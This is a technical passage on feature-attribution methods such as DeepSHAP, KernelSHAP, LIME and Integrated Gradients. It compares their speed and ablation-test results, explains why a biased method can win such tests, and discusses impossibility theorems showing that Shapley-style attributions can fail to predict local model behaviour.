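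Whatever its accuracy, G-DeepSHAP can explain a stacked model without requiring the owners of its parts to reveal their models to each other. The bank can explain its own model and send the credit score's attribution to the company that produced the score. That company can then divide the attribution among its own features and return the result, though the two must agree on the baselines. KernelSHAP and IME have to run the whole pipeline on hybrid inputs, so someone needs access to every model.

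| Pipeline | Speed of G-DeepSHAP | Ablation result |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | About 10 times faster than the rest | Similar to IME, better than KernelSHAP and LIME |
| Mortality loss | About 100 times faster than the rest | Best for negative attributions, competitive for positive ones |
| Credit | Several orders of magnitude faster than IME and KernelSHAP, about 10 times faster than LIME | Competitive with the best, much better than LIME |

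Propagation's speed advantage depends on how many samples the sampling methods use. Chen and colleagues ran these tests before Leverage SHAP and Regression MSR, which reach the same error with fewer runs, were available. Even so, propagation was much faster on all three pipelines, with no clear loss in ablation score.

### Why a biased method can win an ablation test

These ablation tests use only the order of the attributions. In the running example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) with an explicand of (4, 2, 3), the exact Shapley values are (3.17, 1.67, −1.83) and Rescale gives (4, 2, −3). Both rank the features 1, 3, 2 by absolute size, so a test that uses this order scores them the same. RevealCancel gives (3, 1.5, −1.5), which has a thirteenth of Rescale's squared error. But it ties features 2 and 3 in absolute size, so its score could differ from that of the exact values.

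Even the exact order need not get the best score. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, give an example with three features that add 3, 2 and 1 on their own. Features 1 and 2 also have a negative interaction, which we can set to −1.5. Splitting it equally gives Shapley values of 2.25, 1.25 and 1. A test that inserts features one at a time and adds up the outputs then gives:

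| Order of insertion | Outputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (exact Shapley order) | 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 |

A method that wrongly ranked feature 3 above feature 2 would score best on this test. The test follows a single path from baseline to explicand, while a Shapley value averages over all such paths. Hama and colleagues say that each measure is a reasonable proxy for the other, and they consider neither mistaken. They prove that the Shapley order is optimal if the model is an increasing function of a sum of single-feature effects, as in logistic regression. On their two datasets, house prices and particle collisions, KernelSHAP had the best ablation scores overall and Integrated Gradients was nearly as good.

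Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, explained the predictions of a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They searched directly for the ranking of words with the best score. A ranking scores well if removing its top words changes the prediction quickly and restoring them recovers it quickly.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
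| Direct search | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 |
| Random order | 0.006 |

LIME beat SHAP even though it is not designed to estimate Shapley values. Sampling error may account for part of the gap, but the direct search shows that a method can rank first without any connection to Shapley values. Zhou and Shah also point out that one can design a metric that ranks any chosen method first, for instance by measuring distance from that method's output.

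Filling hidden features with their means also creates unrealistic inputs. In the 2019 data, two features in the same group have a correlation of 0.99. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.14. When the test restores a feature that is 2 standard deviations above its mean and leaves the other at its mean, the gap is 14 times that size. The model never saw such inputs in training, so its R² on them partly reflects how it extrapolates. Tests on text can be just as artificial. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) examines tests that keep as few as 5% of the words.

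Shapley values with a fixed baseline also rely on hybrid inputs, so this objection applies to them. But the hybrids in these tests come from a different game, because the tests use one mean input as the baseline and the attributions average over 20 to 1,000 baselines. Retraining the model without the hidden features would avoid the unrealistic inputs, but it takes far more computation and evaluates a different model.

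The 2019 and 2022 ablation results therefore support the claim that DeepSHAP ranks features usefully at high speed, but they do not establish that it approximates the Shapley values more closely than sampling does. A direct check was feasible for the credit pipeline. With 22 features, computing exact values for one applicant and 100 baselines takes about 420 million model runs, or seven minutes at a million runs a second.

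### The impossibility theorems

Even exact Shapley values may not answer a user's question. Someone refused a loan may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods can do no better than guessing on such questions.

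The theorems cover any method that satisfies efficiency and linearity. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The core of the proof needs only one feature, x, with a baseline of 0 and an explicand of 1. Model A returns x. Model B rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Each model's output is 1 higher at the explicand than at the baseline, so efficiency gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But near the explicand, a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers that of B.

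Now consider any rule that looks only at the attribution and answers "rising" with probability p. It is right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B. The general theorem has the same form. If sensitivity and specificity are the chances of a correct answer for the two kinds of behaviour, each in the worst case over models, then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss also achieves equality. The reverse problem also occurs, since changing a model's output only at the baseline changes the attribution without changing the model near the explicand.

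The two main assumptions are that some baselines lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do. DeepLIFT is not on Bilodeau and colleagues' list, but the one-feature argument applies to it too, because if a network uses only one input, efficiency leaves no other feature to credit.

More samples or a better propagation rule would not help, because the attributions in the proof are already exact. Even exact attributions do not guarantee that raising a feature with a positive attribution raises the output, or that a feature with zero attribution has no effect. Users do draw such conclusions, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

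A worst-case theorem does not show how often the problem occurs, so they also average over simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and an explicand of 1. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time if the baselines' average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1. The printed condition is not sufficient, because with n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. The result does hold if the baselines also have a mean of zero.

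The experiments are stronger evidence about practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the attributions could predict if the output rose and how much it changed. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

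These results are compatible with good ablation scores. Replacing x = 1 with the baseline lowers model B's output by 1, as its attribution predicts. An ablation test measures the effect of a large move towards a reference input, while the loan applicant is asking about a small change from their current input.

### Replies and alternatives

The most direct defence is that Shapley values were never meant to describe slopes. As Merrick and Taly argue, Shapley values explain a contrast with chosen reference inputs, and the theorems do not show that they divide this contrast wrongly. This defence is sound, but accepting it means giving up many of the uses that made the methods popular, including advice on how to change a decision.

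*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorems as an unsurprising result about highly nonlinear models, which no linear summary could capture. This doesn't fit the proof well, because model B has only one feature and one bend. The paper gives its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead.

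Grouping features would suit the 2019 data, where each share of the credit could go to any of three nearly identical features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that under such correlation no ranking of all the features can both reflect the model and stay the same when the model is retrained. Retraining with another random seed can reverse the order of two such features up to half the time. They stress that SHAP can still be correct for each model. The instability comes from which of the similar features a model happens to use, so more accurate Shapley values would not remove it. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes the separate objection that exact values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

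Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the methods recover linear models correctly and that real data or training might produce networks with enough structure to make attributions informative, although they found little sign of this in their experiments. The gradient is reliable for very small changes. For larger ones, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many nearby inputs. In their example, a user asks whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time and never report one that is absent. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this approach is practical only for narrow questions.
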